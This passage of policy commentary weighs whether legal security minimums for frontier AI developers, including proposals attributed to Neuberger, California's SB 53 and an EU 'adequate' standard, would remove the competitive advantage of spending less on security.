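When laboratories have similar security, each has a reason to wait for the others to improve first, which is the usual argument for a legal minimum. The requirements Neuberger calls for would address Google's objection, because a rule that bound every frontier developer would remove the advantage of spending less on security. SB 53 does not remove that advantage, because it lets each company describe its own practices. The European duty comes closer, but how close depends on what the Commission accepts as "adequate" and whether it holds every developer to the same standard.
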